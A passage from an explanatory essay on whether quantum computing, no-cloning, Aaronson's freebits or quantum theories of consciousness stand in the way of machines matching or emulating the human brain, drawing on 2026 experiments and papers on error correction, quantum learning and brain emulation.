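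Both algorithms also count how many assignments satisfy a formula, so they are useful for more than 3-SAT. Within a day, Rousseau (2026) used the counting method in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾* to prove a new upper bound on the time needed to factor a number N without using random numbers. The previous best was about N^(1/5) steps, and the new bound grows more slowly than any fixed power of N. It is still not polynomial in the number of digits of N, and the number field sieve is much faster.

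In principle, the counting method also speeds up the classical simulation of quantum circuits. The sum over paths expresses an amplitude as the difference between two counts, and a formula can describe the paths with a few variables for each gate. A classical computer can therefore simulate a circuit with g gates in 2ᵒ⁽ᵍ⁾ steps. If the number of gates grows in proportion to the number of qubits, this is faster than storing every amplitude once the circuits are large enough. But it is far from polynomial, so it doesn't show that BQP equals P.

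The new algorithms don't speed up all of NP. Fortnow gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n cities. The best classical method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT produces a formula with many more than n variables. If it has n², for example, an algorithm that takes 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ²⁾ steps may be slower than 2ⁿ. In 2019 Ambainis and colleagues found a quantum search method for the travelling salesman problem that takes about 1.73ⁿ steps. To make every NP problem subexponential through 3-SAT, an algorithm would have to solve 3-SAT in 2 to the power of nᵒ⁽¹⁾ steps, and the new ones are far slower than that.

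Whether P equals NP remains an open question, as does whether BQP contains NP-complete problems. If P equals NP, then BQP contains all of them, since it contains P. A proof that quantum computers cannot solve NP-complete problems efficiently would therefore also prove that P and NP differ. But even if P and NP differ, a quantum computer might still solve 3-SAT efficiently by exploiting some structure in the formulas that nobody has noticed.

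## What quantum machines have achieved and whether their speed-ups help learning

Quantum algorithms such as Shor's need a machine that almost never makes an error, but real qubits make many. On the IBM processor used in one of 2026's main experiments, a two-qubit gate fails nearly twice in every thousand uses. Breaking RSA would take about a billion operations without an uncorrected error.

### The IBM and Chicago sampling experiment

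On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) announced that its researchers and the University of Chicago had run a computation that is impractical for classical computers. The task was *sampling*, or running a circuit many times and recording the strings of 0s and 1s it produces. The strings have no practical use, but sampling is a useful test because no known classical method can efficiently imitate a large, highly entangled circuit of the right kind.

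The circuit combines two kinds of gate. *Clifford* gates, which include the Hadamard and the controlled-NOT, can create a lot of entanglement, but a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of them. The *T gate* rotates the amplitude of |1⟩ by an eighth of a circle and leaves the amplitude of |0⟩ unchanged. Adding T gates makes the circuit much harder to simulate.

The first version had 70 qubits in a row, 70 layers of two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. In August 2026, Manabe, Gu and Pan calculated the probabilities of all its published outputs in 37.3 minutes on 256 H100 chips (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*). A simulator that follows the circuit through time may have to store 2⁷⁰ amplitudes, but theirs moved along the row of qubits instead. Only 35 gates connect each qubit to the next, and each gate doubles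 the number of entries to store, so their largest table had 2³⁵ entries. The number of T gates made no difference to this method.

The IBM team then joined the ends of the row to form a ring. A sweep around a ring has two edges to track, which roughly doubles the exponent. In the revised version of *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026) used 64 qubits, 73 layers and 314 T gates, with 12 more qubits to check for errors.

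The checks rely on regularities that hold whenever the circuit runs correctly. In the entangled state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, for example, the two qubits always match. A third qubit can test whether they match without revealing whether they are 0 or 1, and a mismatch shows that one has flipped. The regularities in the IBM circuit are more complicated and involve many qubits at different times. Its checks catch 93% of single errors, and the team discarded every run that failed a check.

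About one run in 2,600 passed the checks, which left 1,389 samples after 14.5 minutes. In a version of the circuit without T gates, the runs that passed had a *fidelity* of 0.38, where 1 is a perfect match with the intended state; it would have been about 0.003 without the checks. The team placed the T gates where they would not disturb the checks, and calculated that adding them could lower the fidelity by at most about 0.01. This gave a lower bound of 0.349 on the full circuit's fidelity, with 95% confidence.

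The claim that classical computers cannot keep up depends on unproven assumptions. One is that calculating the probability of a particular output, to within a tiny error, is as hard as counting the solutions of any 3-SAT formula. Another is that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse to a fixed level. Even if both are true, they concern circuits of growing size, so they don't show that this particular circuit is hard to simulate. The team tried the leading classical methods on it and found them all impractical. Storing every amplitude, for instance, would take 16,384 times as much memory as a 50-qubit simulation at the same precision. But the team had also judged the first version infeasible to simulate, about two weeks before Manabe and colleagues simulated it. IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* describes a public tracker where others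 can challenge such claims.

Discarding faulty runs works only for fairly short computations. With the same error rates and twice as many gates, about one run in seven million would pass.

### Error correction and the threshold

Longer computations have to correct errors as they go. An error-correcting code spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones and measures checks again and again, and a classical program called a *decoder* works out which errors probably occurred. The checks need extra qubits and gates, which cause errors of their own. The *threshold theorem* shows that correction still wins if physical errors are rare enough and only weakly correlated. For a code of *distance* d, which can correct any (d − 1)/2 errors, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

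(p/p_th)^((d + 1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold. Each time d increases by 2, the logical error rate changes by a factor of p/p_th. If p is twice the threshold, a larger code makes matters worse. If p is a tenth of the threshold, each step makes the logical qubit ten times as reliable.

Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, tested this on Helios, a processor from the company Quantinuum that uses trapped barium ions as qubits. Each run stored one logical qubit for 20 rounds of checks:

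| Distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Logical error rate per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Errors fell about twelvefold with each step. The last figure is imprecise because it comes from only three failures, but even the top of its error range, 9 × 10⁻⁶, is far below the rate at distance 5. Hughes (2026) reported the result in November in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*. Part of the improvement came from returning ions that had slipped out of the two states used for 0 and 1, which reduced the logical error rate eightfold at distance 5. In a separate experiment on Helios with a different code, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) found that errors fell 4.5-fold from a smaller code to a larger one.

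Quantinuum's team also computed with logical qubits. At distance 5, random two-qubit Clifford operations failed about 7 times in 100,000, a tenth of the rate at distance 3. A general-purpose quantum computer also needs T gates or an equivalent, which are harder to protect from errors. The team decoded the data after the experiment, although some of its decoders were fast enough to keep up with the machine.

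If errors kept falling twelvefold per step, a code of distance 23 would bring them below 10⁻¹³ per round. That code would need about 800 physical qubits per logical qubit, and Helios has 98 physical qubits in total.

### How large a machine would break encryption

Estimates for factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key show how large a useful quantum computer might have to be. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) traces how they have fallen since 2019:

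| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| 2025, superconducting | Just under 1 million | Under a week |
| Early 2026, "Pinnacle" design | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| October 2026, cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

Much of the early improvement came from better algorithms. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) attributes the 2025 drop to a method that cut the number of logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400. Later designs pack logical qubits more densely but depend on harder engineering. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that Pinnacle needs long-range connections between qubits and codes that nobody has simulated extensively.

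The lowest figure in the table comes from *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026). A *cat qubit* stores 0 and 1 as two opposite oscillations of a microwave field. Adding photons to the field makes accidental flips between 0 and 1 exponentially rarer, while errors in the sign of an amplitude increase only in proportion to the number of photons, so the error-correcting code can mainly target sign errors. The estimate assumes that each qubit goes about a hundred years without a flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If each qubit flipped every hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

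*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives an even lower minimum number of qubits for a machine built from individual atoms. With 26,000 atoms, it could break a common 256-bit elliptic-curve key in a few days, but RSA-2048 would take 10 to 100 times as long. According to the same paper, the most advanced processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits. They fall even further short in reliability. *Quantum computers will not be that different* (2026) estimates that breaking RSA-2048 requires a billion Toffoli gates with error rates below 10⁻¹³. The IBM circuit had 2,336 two-qubit gates, not counting those used for the checks, and most of its runs failed.

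### Kalai's argument that noise will win

The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that large-scale quantum computing is impossible. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), he questions the threshold theorem's assumption that errors are only weakly correlated. He conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, noise has some chance of scrambling both at once. He expects this chance to be about as large as for two qubits that have just gone through a gate together, even if the pair became entangled indirectly.

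In Kalai's example, one gate links qubits 1 and 2, another links 2 and 3, and measuring qubit 2 leaves 1 and 3 entangled. Suppose each gate scrambles its pair with probability t = 0.005. In a standard noise model, qubits 1 and 3 are both scrambled only if both gates fail, which has probability t² = 0.000025. Kalai expects a probability near 0.005, about 200 times higher.

Error-correcting codes entangle many qubits. If every pair had correlated errors of this size, large numbers of qubits would sometimes fail together. A distance-7 code can correct any three errors, but it can't recover if half its qubits are scrambled, and neither could a larger code.

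Kalai doesn't propose a physical mechanism. He arrived at the conjecture by asking what kind of noise would defeat error correction, and he did not think it should change other people's minds about quantum computers. He considers the conjecture open but testable on existing devices.

Quantinuum's results, released the following month, are strong evidence against frequent large-scale scrambling. If noise scrambled the whole code once in a thousand rounds, the logical error rate could not fall far below one in a thousand at any distance, but at distance 7 it was about five in a million. Lavasani and colleagues also found that each check's results were correlated only with results from the same and adjacent rounds, so they saw no sign of errors linked over longer times.

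The team did not test the conjecture directly, because it did not measure how often noise scrambled particular pairs. The 580,000 rounds at distance 7 were also too few to reveal a correlated error that happens once in a billion rounds, which would still ruin a long computation such as factoring. But Kalai also expects even early milestones towards useful quantum computers to be impossible, which is hard to reconcile with errors falling by a factor of twelve as the code grows.

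If Kalai is right, the brain cannot be a powerful quantum computer either, because his conjecture is meant to apply to every physical implementation. If he is wrong, engineers can build quantum computers too. Neither case supports the claim that quantum computing prevents machines from matching the brain's abilities.

### Solving linear equations

Brains don't factor large numbers. Perception, prediction and learning mostly involve finding patterns in large amounts of data, and many methods for doing so come down to solving a system of linear equations, Ax = b. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd found a quantum algorithm for this. A small system shows how it works:

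1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1
0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ = 0

1. The computer stores the right-hand side, b = (1, 0), as amplitudes. With N equations this takes only log₂ N qubits, so 30 qubits are enough for a billion equations.
2. The table of coefficients, A, stretches some directions without turning them. Here it stretches (1, 1) by a factor of 2 and (1, −1) by a factor of 1, and b is an equal mixture of the two. The computer finds these factors with the same Fourier method that measures a molecule's energy.
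3. It divides the amplitude of each direction by its stretching factor. No gate can do this directly, so the computer rotates an extra qubit by an amount that depends on the factor, measures it, and starts again if the result is wrong.
4. It erases the stored factors. The remaining amplitudes are in the ratio 3 to −1, which matches the solution, x₁ = 0.75 and x₂ = −0.25.

For suitable systems, the number of quantum steps grows as a power of log N, whereas the best general classical methods take at least N steps. This advantage is probably real, because a fast classical method for all such systems could also be used to simulate quantum computers efficiently. But *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists strict conditions. A short rule has to describe A and b, because loading a billion unrelated numbers takes about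 a billion steps. A's largest stretching factor must not be too many times its smallest. The user must also need only a summary of the solution, such as an average, because reading out the whole solution takes at least N measurements. Estimating that summary to within 0.001 takes about a million measurements.

Data from eyes and ears can rarely be generated by a short rule, so one proposal is to hold all the data in a quantum memory that lets the computer look up many items in superposition. According to Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, the classical electronics needed to run such a memory could often solve the problem without the quantum computer.

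### Tang's classical algorithms

In 2018 Ewin Tang refuted one of the best-known claims of an exponential quantum speed-up for learning. The claim was about a quantum algorithm that could recommend films from a huge table of users' ratings, provided the table was stored in a way that made it quick to load as a quantum state. Tang noticed that storing the table this way also helps an ordinary computer.

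Measuring a quantum state that stores the ratings 3 and 4 gives the 3 with probability 9/25 and the 4 with probability 16/25. The storage scheme lets a classical program draw samples with the same probabilities. Because most people's tastes follow a few common patterns, a small sample of rows and columns chosen this way is enough to approximate the whole table. Tang's program then computes a recommendation from the sample.

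Tang and others extended the approach to principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data, and to other methods. *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, for a broad class of linear algebra problems, classical algorithms with comparable access to the data reduce the quantum speed-up from exponential to polynomial. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (2026) finds that the remaining gap is quartic, meaning that the number of steps a classical algorithm needs can be about the fourth power of the number a quantum algorithm needs, and that no better classical algorithm can close this gap. Tang's method also needs data with a few dominant patterns, so it does not replace the quantum algorithm for every system of equations.

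Kammerlander and colleagues describe another quartic speed-up, for finding a weak pattern that appears only when three or more variables are considered together. It applies when the signal is too faint for fast classical methods but still strong enough to detect. Ordinary principal component analysis, which looks at variables in pairs, does not benefit. The proofs assume idealised random noise, and it is not yet known whether the speed-up holds for real data. For a related problem, a new classical algorithm has cut the quantum advantage from quartic to quadratic in some cases.

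### Flat training landscapes

Another approach is modelled on neural networks. A *parameterised quantum circuit* has adjustable gates, and a classical program changes their settings in small steps to improve the output. The program has to measure whether each step helps.

Suppose n qubits start at 0, each gate rotates one of them by an adjustable angle, and the goal is for every qubit to give 0 when measured. With random angles, each qubit gives 0 half the time on average, so the chance that all of them do is about 2⁻ⁿ. For 50 qubits, that is roughly one in 10¹⁵. Almost any small change to the angles has no visible effect on the result, so the program can't use the result to choose how to adjust them. Researchers call such a flat region a *barren plateau*. A better measure of success, such as the share of qubits that give 0, solves the problem in this simple case, but many deep, highly entangled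 circuits have barren plateaus under any measure.

Designs that avoid flat training landscapes may lose their quantum advantage. Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues examined many common designs in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (2023) and found that they often avoid flatness by confining the computation to a small set of states. A classical computer can then simulate the training, although it may first need some measurements from a quantum device. The evidence is case by case, so other designs could be both trainable and hard to simulate.

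Kempkes, Gil-Fuster and colleagues (2026), in *Cautious optimism for deep parameterized quantum circuits*, found that enlarging a circuit that can be trained can reduce its errors on new data. In simulations with 8 qubits and up to 48 training examples, these errors peaked when the number of adjustable settings matched the number of values the circuit had to fit, then fell as the circuit grew further. Large neural networks behave similarly. The result eases the worry that large quantum models will perform poorly on new data, but it does not solve the training problem or show that these models beat classical ones.

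Direct comparisons have so far been disappointing. *Matched but Not Better* (2026) tested quantum models on six sets of clinical data and found that they matched classical models but did not beat them. *Quantum Computing for Network Security Classification* (2026) found that quantum kernels, which judge how similar two items are by comparing quantum states, detected network attacks only about as well as classical kernels.

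### Advantages that researchers have proved

Quantum computers have a large advantage on some artificial data. In 2021 Yunchao Liu, Srinivasan Arunachalam and Kristan Temme built a learning problem from the arithmetic behind encryption. A small version divides powers of 2 by 11, starting with 1, and sorts the remainders into two groups. The first five remainders, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 5, form one group, and the next five, 10, 9, 7, 3 and 6, form the other. The task is to learn from labelled examples which group a number belongs to. When the numbers are large enough, no known efficient classical method can predict the labels noticeably better than guessing, but a quantum computer can use a version of Shor's algorithm to recover each number's exponent, which determines its group. Nothing suggests that faces or sentences have this kind of structure.

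Quantum computers have a more natural advantage in learning from quantum data. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved that storing copies of an unknown quantum state and measuring them two at a time lets a learner predict some of its properties from exponentially fewer copies than measuring each one separately. They demonstrated the effect with up to 40 qubits. This could help physicists study materials, but the senses send the brain classical signals.

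Zhao and colleagues proved the first large advantage for common learning tasks on classical data, a saving in memory. Their machine receives one random example at a time, adjusts its qubits and discards the example. To learn a table of yes-or-no entries, it turns the amplitude for an entry slightly whenever a "yes" for that entry arrives. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (2026) explains that the turns are sized to add up to about half a circle, which flips the sign of the amplitude. With a thousand entries and a million examples, each entry comes up about a thousand times, so each turn is a thousandth of a half circle. A quantum algorithm can then use the table in superposition, although the machine never stored it.

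For some forms of classification and dimension reduction, the number of qubits a quantum machine needs grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features. Any classical machine doing the same job from the same stream of examples needs memory that grows almost in proportion to the number of features. The proof doesn't depend on unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. The result is consistent with Holevo's limit on how much information can be read from qubits, because the quantum machine answers a question about the data as a whole and cannot recall individual examples.

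The team simulated the method on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in blood cells. With fewer than 60 logical qubits, it matched classical methods that used 10,000 to a million times as much memory. Even the upper figure amounts to at most 60 million numbers, which fit easily on a phone. The quantum machine also isn't exponentially faster, since it must still process a number of examples roughly proportional to the size of the data set. It must keep its qubits coherent throughout, and *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching* (2026) identifies the link between the incoming data and the running quantum computation as a practical obstacle.

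### Tasks that brains do well

Planning and problem-solving often involve searching through possibilities, and Grover's algorithm offers a quadratic speed-up for such searches. Kammerlander and colleagues consider quadratic speed-ups unlikely to outweigh the overhead of error correction. If a logical quantum step takes 10 microseconds and a classical step takes a nanosecond, the quantum search is faster only above about 100 million candidates. Against 10,000 classical processors working in parallel, the threshold rises to about 10¹⁶. People make most decisions by using what they know to narrow the options to far fewer than that.

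Quantum hardware is therefore not known to help with recognising faces, understanding speech or controlling movement. Its one proven advantage for everyday kinds of data is that it saves memory, and a brain with roughly 10¹⁴ synapses does not obviously lack memory. Researchers could still discover a quantum method that learns faster from ordinary experience. Until they do, the brain's skill at these tasks is not evidence that it uses quantum computing, and the lack of a quantum computer is not known to prevent anyone from building a machine that matches the brain.

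## What a working replica of the brain would have to copy

A "replica" of the brain could be a machine with the brain's abilities, an emulation of one person's brain, or an exact physical duplicate. Different quantum obstacles would block different goals:

| Goal | What has to match | Quantum obstacle that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with the brain's abilities | What brains can do | Non-computable physics, if the abilities depend on it |
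| An emulation of a particular brain | One person's memories, skills and habits, and the processes behind them | Non-computable physics, or unknown quantum states that nobody can copy, if those traits depend on them |
| An exact physical duplicate | The complete quantum state | The no-cloning theorem |

A machine with the brain's abilities and an emulation of a brain would both be *functional replicas*, which do what the brain does without matching its exact physical state. The table omits large-scale entanglement because, if the brain relied on it, only ordinary chips would be ruled out, and engineers could use quantum hardware instead.

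*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outward results as the original, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

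### The no-cloning theorem

The no-cloning theorem follows from the *linearity* of quantum mechanics, which means that each alternative in a superposition evolves separately and keeps its amplitude. A device that correctly copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ therefore turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into

a|0⟩|0⟩ + b|1⟩|1⟩

Two independent copies would instead be in the state

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|0⟩|0⟩ + ab|0⟩|1⟩ + ab|1⟩|0⟩ + b²|1⟩|1⟩

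The two results can agree only if ab = 0, so the device fails for every true superposition. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the amplitudes are:

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the device produces | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Two true copies | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Adding a measurement to the device doesn't help, because the measuring apparatus is also a quantum system and the same proof covers it. Imperfect copying is possible, but it works badly for large systems. The best device for copying an unknown qubit makes two copies, each with a five in six chance of passing a test for the original state. If it copied 100 separate qubits, the chance that one set of copies would pass every test would be about one in 80 million.

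The theorem applies only to unknown states. As *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* points out, anyone who knows how a state was prepared can prepare it again. The theorem also allows copying when ab = 0, meaning the state is definitely 0 or definitely 1, which is why computers can copy files. A microscope can likewise record the brain's wiring without disturbing a superposition, because many surrounding particles already carry information about where each synapse is.

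Building another system of the same kind doesn't require copying an existing one. A factory can make a million working chips without matching the quantum states of their atoms, and newborns have working brains that nobody copied from other brains.

The theorem also allows an exact state to move from one place to another. In *quantum teleportation*, the sender and receiver share an entangled pair of qubits. The sender measures their half of the pair together with the qubit to be moved, then sends the result as two ordinary bits. The receiver uses these bits to put the other half into the original state. The sender's measurement destroys the original, so there is never a second copy. Teleporting a whole brain is far beyond any foreseeable technology, but the no-cloning theorem doesn't forbid it.

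### Aaronson's proposal about unpredictable choices

Programmers can copy a program, run it again from the same starting point and move it to another machine, but nobody knows how to do any of this with a brain. Aaronson asks whether the obstacle is only practical.

His interest comes partly from the puzzles that copying a mind would create. If a scanner could "fax" a traveller to Mars, for example, somebody would have to decide what to do with the original left on Earth. These puzzles would not arise if minds could not be copied, but he accepts that this doesn't show copying is impossible.

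*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* develops the idea in terms of *Knightian uncertainty*, which means uncertainty that nobody can reliably express as probabilities. Ordinary quantum randomness doesn't qualify. Physicists cannot say when a radioactive atom will decay, but they can calculate the odds exactly. Aaronson thinks that a choice governed by such odds would be no freer than a spin of a roulette wheel. He describes how a brain might be unpredictable in the stronger sense:

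1. The universe began in some quantum state, and no known law determines all its details. Some qubits from that time may have survived without leaving a record of their state anywhere else. Aaronson calls them *freebits*.
2. A freebit reaches someone's brain, perhaps carried by a photon. It slightly changes the paths of a few molecules near a sodium channel, the channel opens, and a neuron fires that would otherwise have stayed silent.
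3. Chaotic activity in the brain amplifies the difference until it changes a decision.
4. To forecast the decision, an outsider would need to know the freebit's state. The outsider cannot copy the freebit, would disturb it by measuring it, and cannot find its state recorded elsewhere. Even the odds of the decision are therefore unknowable.

The requirement that no record exists is strict. If the photon came from a laser, an outsider could inspect the laser and calculate the probabilities from its settings. Aaronson's best candidate for a source that meets the requirement is the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation that has travelled through space since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. He sees two problems with it. The hot gas that emitted the radiation might have contained a readable record, and a person deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would seem to lose their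 freedom.

The amplification also has to be fast and confined to the brain. Aaronson thinks a delay of ten seconds between the quantum event and the decision would be acceptable, but a year would not. If the same photon also changed many things outside the brain, an outsider could measure those instead.

### Objections to the proposal

One objection is that people are often easy to predict. Aaronson replies that a machine might predict what people will order for dinner but not the few decisions that shape their lives. But if most choices are predictable, most of what people do doesn't depend on freebits.

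Another objection is that the weather is also chaotic, yet nobody thinks it is free. Aaronson suggests that a butterfly may change whether a storm occurs on a particular day next year without noticeably changing the storm's probability, because so many other small disturbances average out. A neuron close to its threshold might be different, since whether it fires could affect the rest of a person's life. He acknowledges that this is a guess about how brains work.

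Aaronson considers an objection about a gerbil the most serious. In this thought experiment, an AI program converses as well as a person. When it occasionally has to choose between two equally good options, it breaks the tie using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If those movements involve freebits, the AI is unpredictable in the required sense. Disconnecting the gerbil would remove the AI's "freedom" but leave its intelligence intact, so the freebits seem irrelevant to anything that matters about a mind.

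Aaronson replies that an engineer can unplug the gerbil and leave the program unchanged, whereas the brain's noise may be inseparable from its thinking. A scanner that recorded ever finer details might start to disturb quantum states before it had captured everything relevant to thought. He acknowledges that the details relevant to thought might instead be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which scanning disturbs quantum states, in which case the scanner could record a person's whole mind safely. The models of neurons described earlier support this second possibility, because in them thought depends on signals that involve thousands of ions or more.

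The proposal also conflicts with a thought experiment in which a person in a superposition chooses a favourite colour in one branch and a favourite flavour of ice cream in the other. The same freebits would have to influence both choices. Aaronson accepts that the person would lose this kind of freedom during the experiment. He adds that the experiment is probably impossible with a biological human, who constantly interacts with the surroundings.

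Aaronson is sceptical of his own proposal. He claims only that it is coherent and that evidence could count against it, for example if scientists learned to predict people as accurately as they predict comets. He treats the brain as a classical computing organ that may be sensitive to microscopic events, so the proposal requires neither quantum computing in neurons nor non-computable physics. He also sees no barrier to a digital computer passing for human in conversation. Even if freebits exist, a digital imitation of a particular person might fool that person's closest friends and relatives for decades.

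The proposal would therefore limit prediction much more than replication. Sandberg and Bostrom require an emulation of an individual to keep most of the person's memories and skills and to resemble that person's brain more closely than any other brain. An emulation that replaced freebits with random numbers might get the odds of some decisions wrong but could still meet this standard.

### How much detail an emulation needs

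Sandberg and Bostrom organised a workshop on brain emulation in Oxford in 2007. Their report uses a scale of eleven levels of detail, adapted from one proposed there by the neuroscientist John Fiala:

| Level | What the model contains |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mental functions, brain regions, or the average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire, and the changing states of their synapses |
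| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations and voltages in the different parts of each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules |
| 7–9 | Proteins, gene activity, and how proteins combine and where they are |
| 10 | Positions of individual molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Quantum states appear explicitly only at level 11. Quantum chemistry affects the other levels, for example by determining how quickly an ion channel opens, but a modeller can measure that speed and use it in a level 5 model.

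This shortcut works if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*, meaning that large-scale behaviour doesn't depend on the details at much smaller scales. A computer has it, so a programmer can predict a program's output without tracking the electric currents in each transistor. A turbulent fluid lacks it because small eddies keep affecting large ones. If the brain had no scale separation at any level, whole brain emulation would be infeasible.

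In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected levels 4 to 6 to be enough. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. None of the reported answers was level 11. The poll records the expectations of a small group already interested in emulation, so it is weak evidence about what a working emulation requires.

Sandberg and Bostrom also rated quantum computation "very unlikely" to be necessary, but expected profound difficulties if it was. They estimated that the brain contains about 10¹⁶ microtubules. If each stored one qubit and all of them shared an entangled state, a direct classical simulation would have to track 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ amplitudes. If entanglement stayed within each cell, a brain emulation would need about 10¹¹ connected quantum computers with 130,000 qubits each. They found it odd that evolution would build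 a large, energy-hungry brain if each cell had so much computing power.

Scanning could be a greater obstacle than computing. Most proposed methods preserve a dead brain with chemicals or by freezing, cut it into thin slices and photograph them. This would destroy any delicate quantum states, and even a gentler scanner could not get around the no-cloning theorem, which rules out making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. An emulation of a particular person would fail if the missing states held that person's memories or character. A machine with human abilities would not need that person's quantum states, since a newborn child can develop those abilities without them.

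Medical cases suggest that the missing states don't hold a person's memories or character. Sandberg and Bostrom point to people who nearly drowned in cold water and recovered after their brain activity temporarily stopped. Whatever made them the same person must have survived the interruption, which points to the brain's structure rather than a superposition that lasts only milliseconds. These cases are weaker evidence against a role for nuclear spins, which might stay coherent for longer.

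Sandberg and Bostrom also suggest using the brain's thermal noise, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, to judge how much precision a model needs. Energy differences smaller than this should usually not affect the brain. They make an exception for isolated parts of the brain, where heat might not mask such small differences. Fisher's phosphorus nuclei would be one example, so the noise argument alone cannot rule out his proposal.

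In a 2025 review of the field, Zanichelli and colleagues rate emulations on seven features of the model, including the accuracy of its wiring diagram, its variety of cell types, its ability to learn, and its chemical signalling. None of the seven concerns quantum states. The most detailed neurons on their scale consist of several connected compartments, which corresponds roughly to level 5. Zanichelli and colleagues call the necessary level of detail an empirical question and leave open whether emulation will require individual molecules and their shapes.

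Classical models have had some success with small animals. Models based on the wiring of the fruit fly's brain have predicted how its neurons respond during feeding and grooming, and models of the roundworm *C. elegans* reproduce some of its movements. These results show that some behaviour depends mostly on features the models include, but not that a complete emulation could leave out everything else.

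Current brain models still omit most chemical signals and the cells that support neurons, so their failures do not point to quantum effects. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend measuring the wiring, activity and molecules of the same individual worms, fish and flies, and using the results to find out which details matter.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* requires the brain's full initial quantum state, which is close to what an exact duplicate would need. An emulation needs it only if the brain has no scale separation at any level above individual particles. A machine with the brain's abilities doesn't have to model a brain. Today's AI systems use networks of simplified units comparable to level 3, and they match skilled people at some tasks.

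### A quantum requirement for consciousness alone

Some people accept that an ordinary computer could do everything a brain does but think it would need quantum processes to be conscious. Campero and colleagues separate this claim from Penrose's by sorting objections to digital consciousness according to whether they concern what a system can do, the algorithm it follows, or the physical material that runs it. Penrose's claim that consciousness requires a non-computable ability is about what a system can do, so a machine's performance could count against it. If quantum properties of the material determine consciousness, however, a machine could perform perfectly without having them.

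Hartmut Neven, who works on quantum computing at Google, proposes that conscious experience arises whenever a quantum superposition forms, rather than when one collapses, as in Orch OR. Chandaria and colleagues note that both theories rule out consciousness in today's AI systems, which run on classical bits, but leave open the possibility of conscious machines that use qubits.

Their framework, published in September 2026, describes any system at five levels:

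1. its behaviour
2. the computation that produces the behaviour
3. the pattern of cause and effect among its physical parts
4. the ways it maintains itself as an organism
5. its interaction with its environment

Theories of consciousness disagree about which of these descriptions is detailed enough to settle whether the system is conscious. If the computation is enough, two systems that run the same algorithm are either both conscious or both not.

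A quantum requirement is not a sixth level in this scheme. It restricts which materials or physical processes can play the roles that the other levels describe. Suppose engineers built two functional replicas of the same conscious person, one on ordinary chips and one on quantum hardware, and both ran the same algorithm:

| | Brain | Replica on ordinary chips | Replica on quantum hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
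| Abilities | Human | Human | Human |
| Conscious, if the computation is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conscious, if it also requires qubits | Yes | No | Possibly |

The quantum requirement changes only the last row. It gives no reason to expect the replica running on ordinary chips to reason worse, speak less fluently or make poorer decisions.

Chandaria and colleagues combine competing theories by weighting each one according to how plausible a person finds it. In a simplified version of their method, someone might think a particular AI system has a 60% chance of being conscious if its material doesn't matter. If that person also gives a 30% chance to a quantum requirement that ordinary chips cannot meet, the overall estimate falls to

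0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 0% = 42%

The system's scores on tests of ability stay exactly the same.

### Whether simulating the quantum process would be enough

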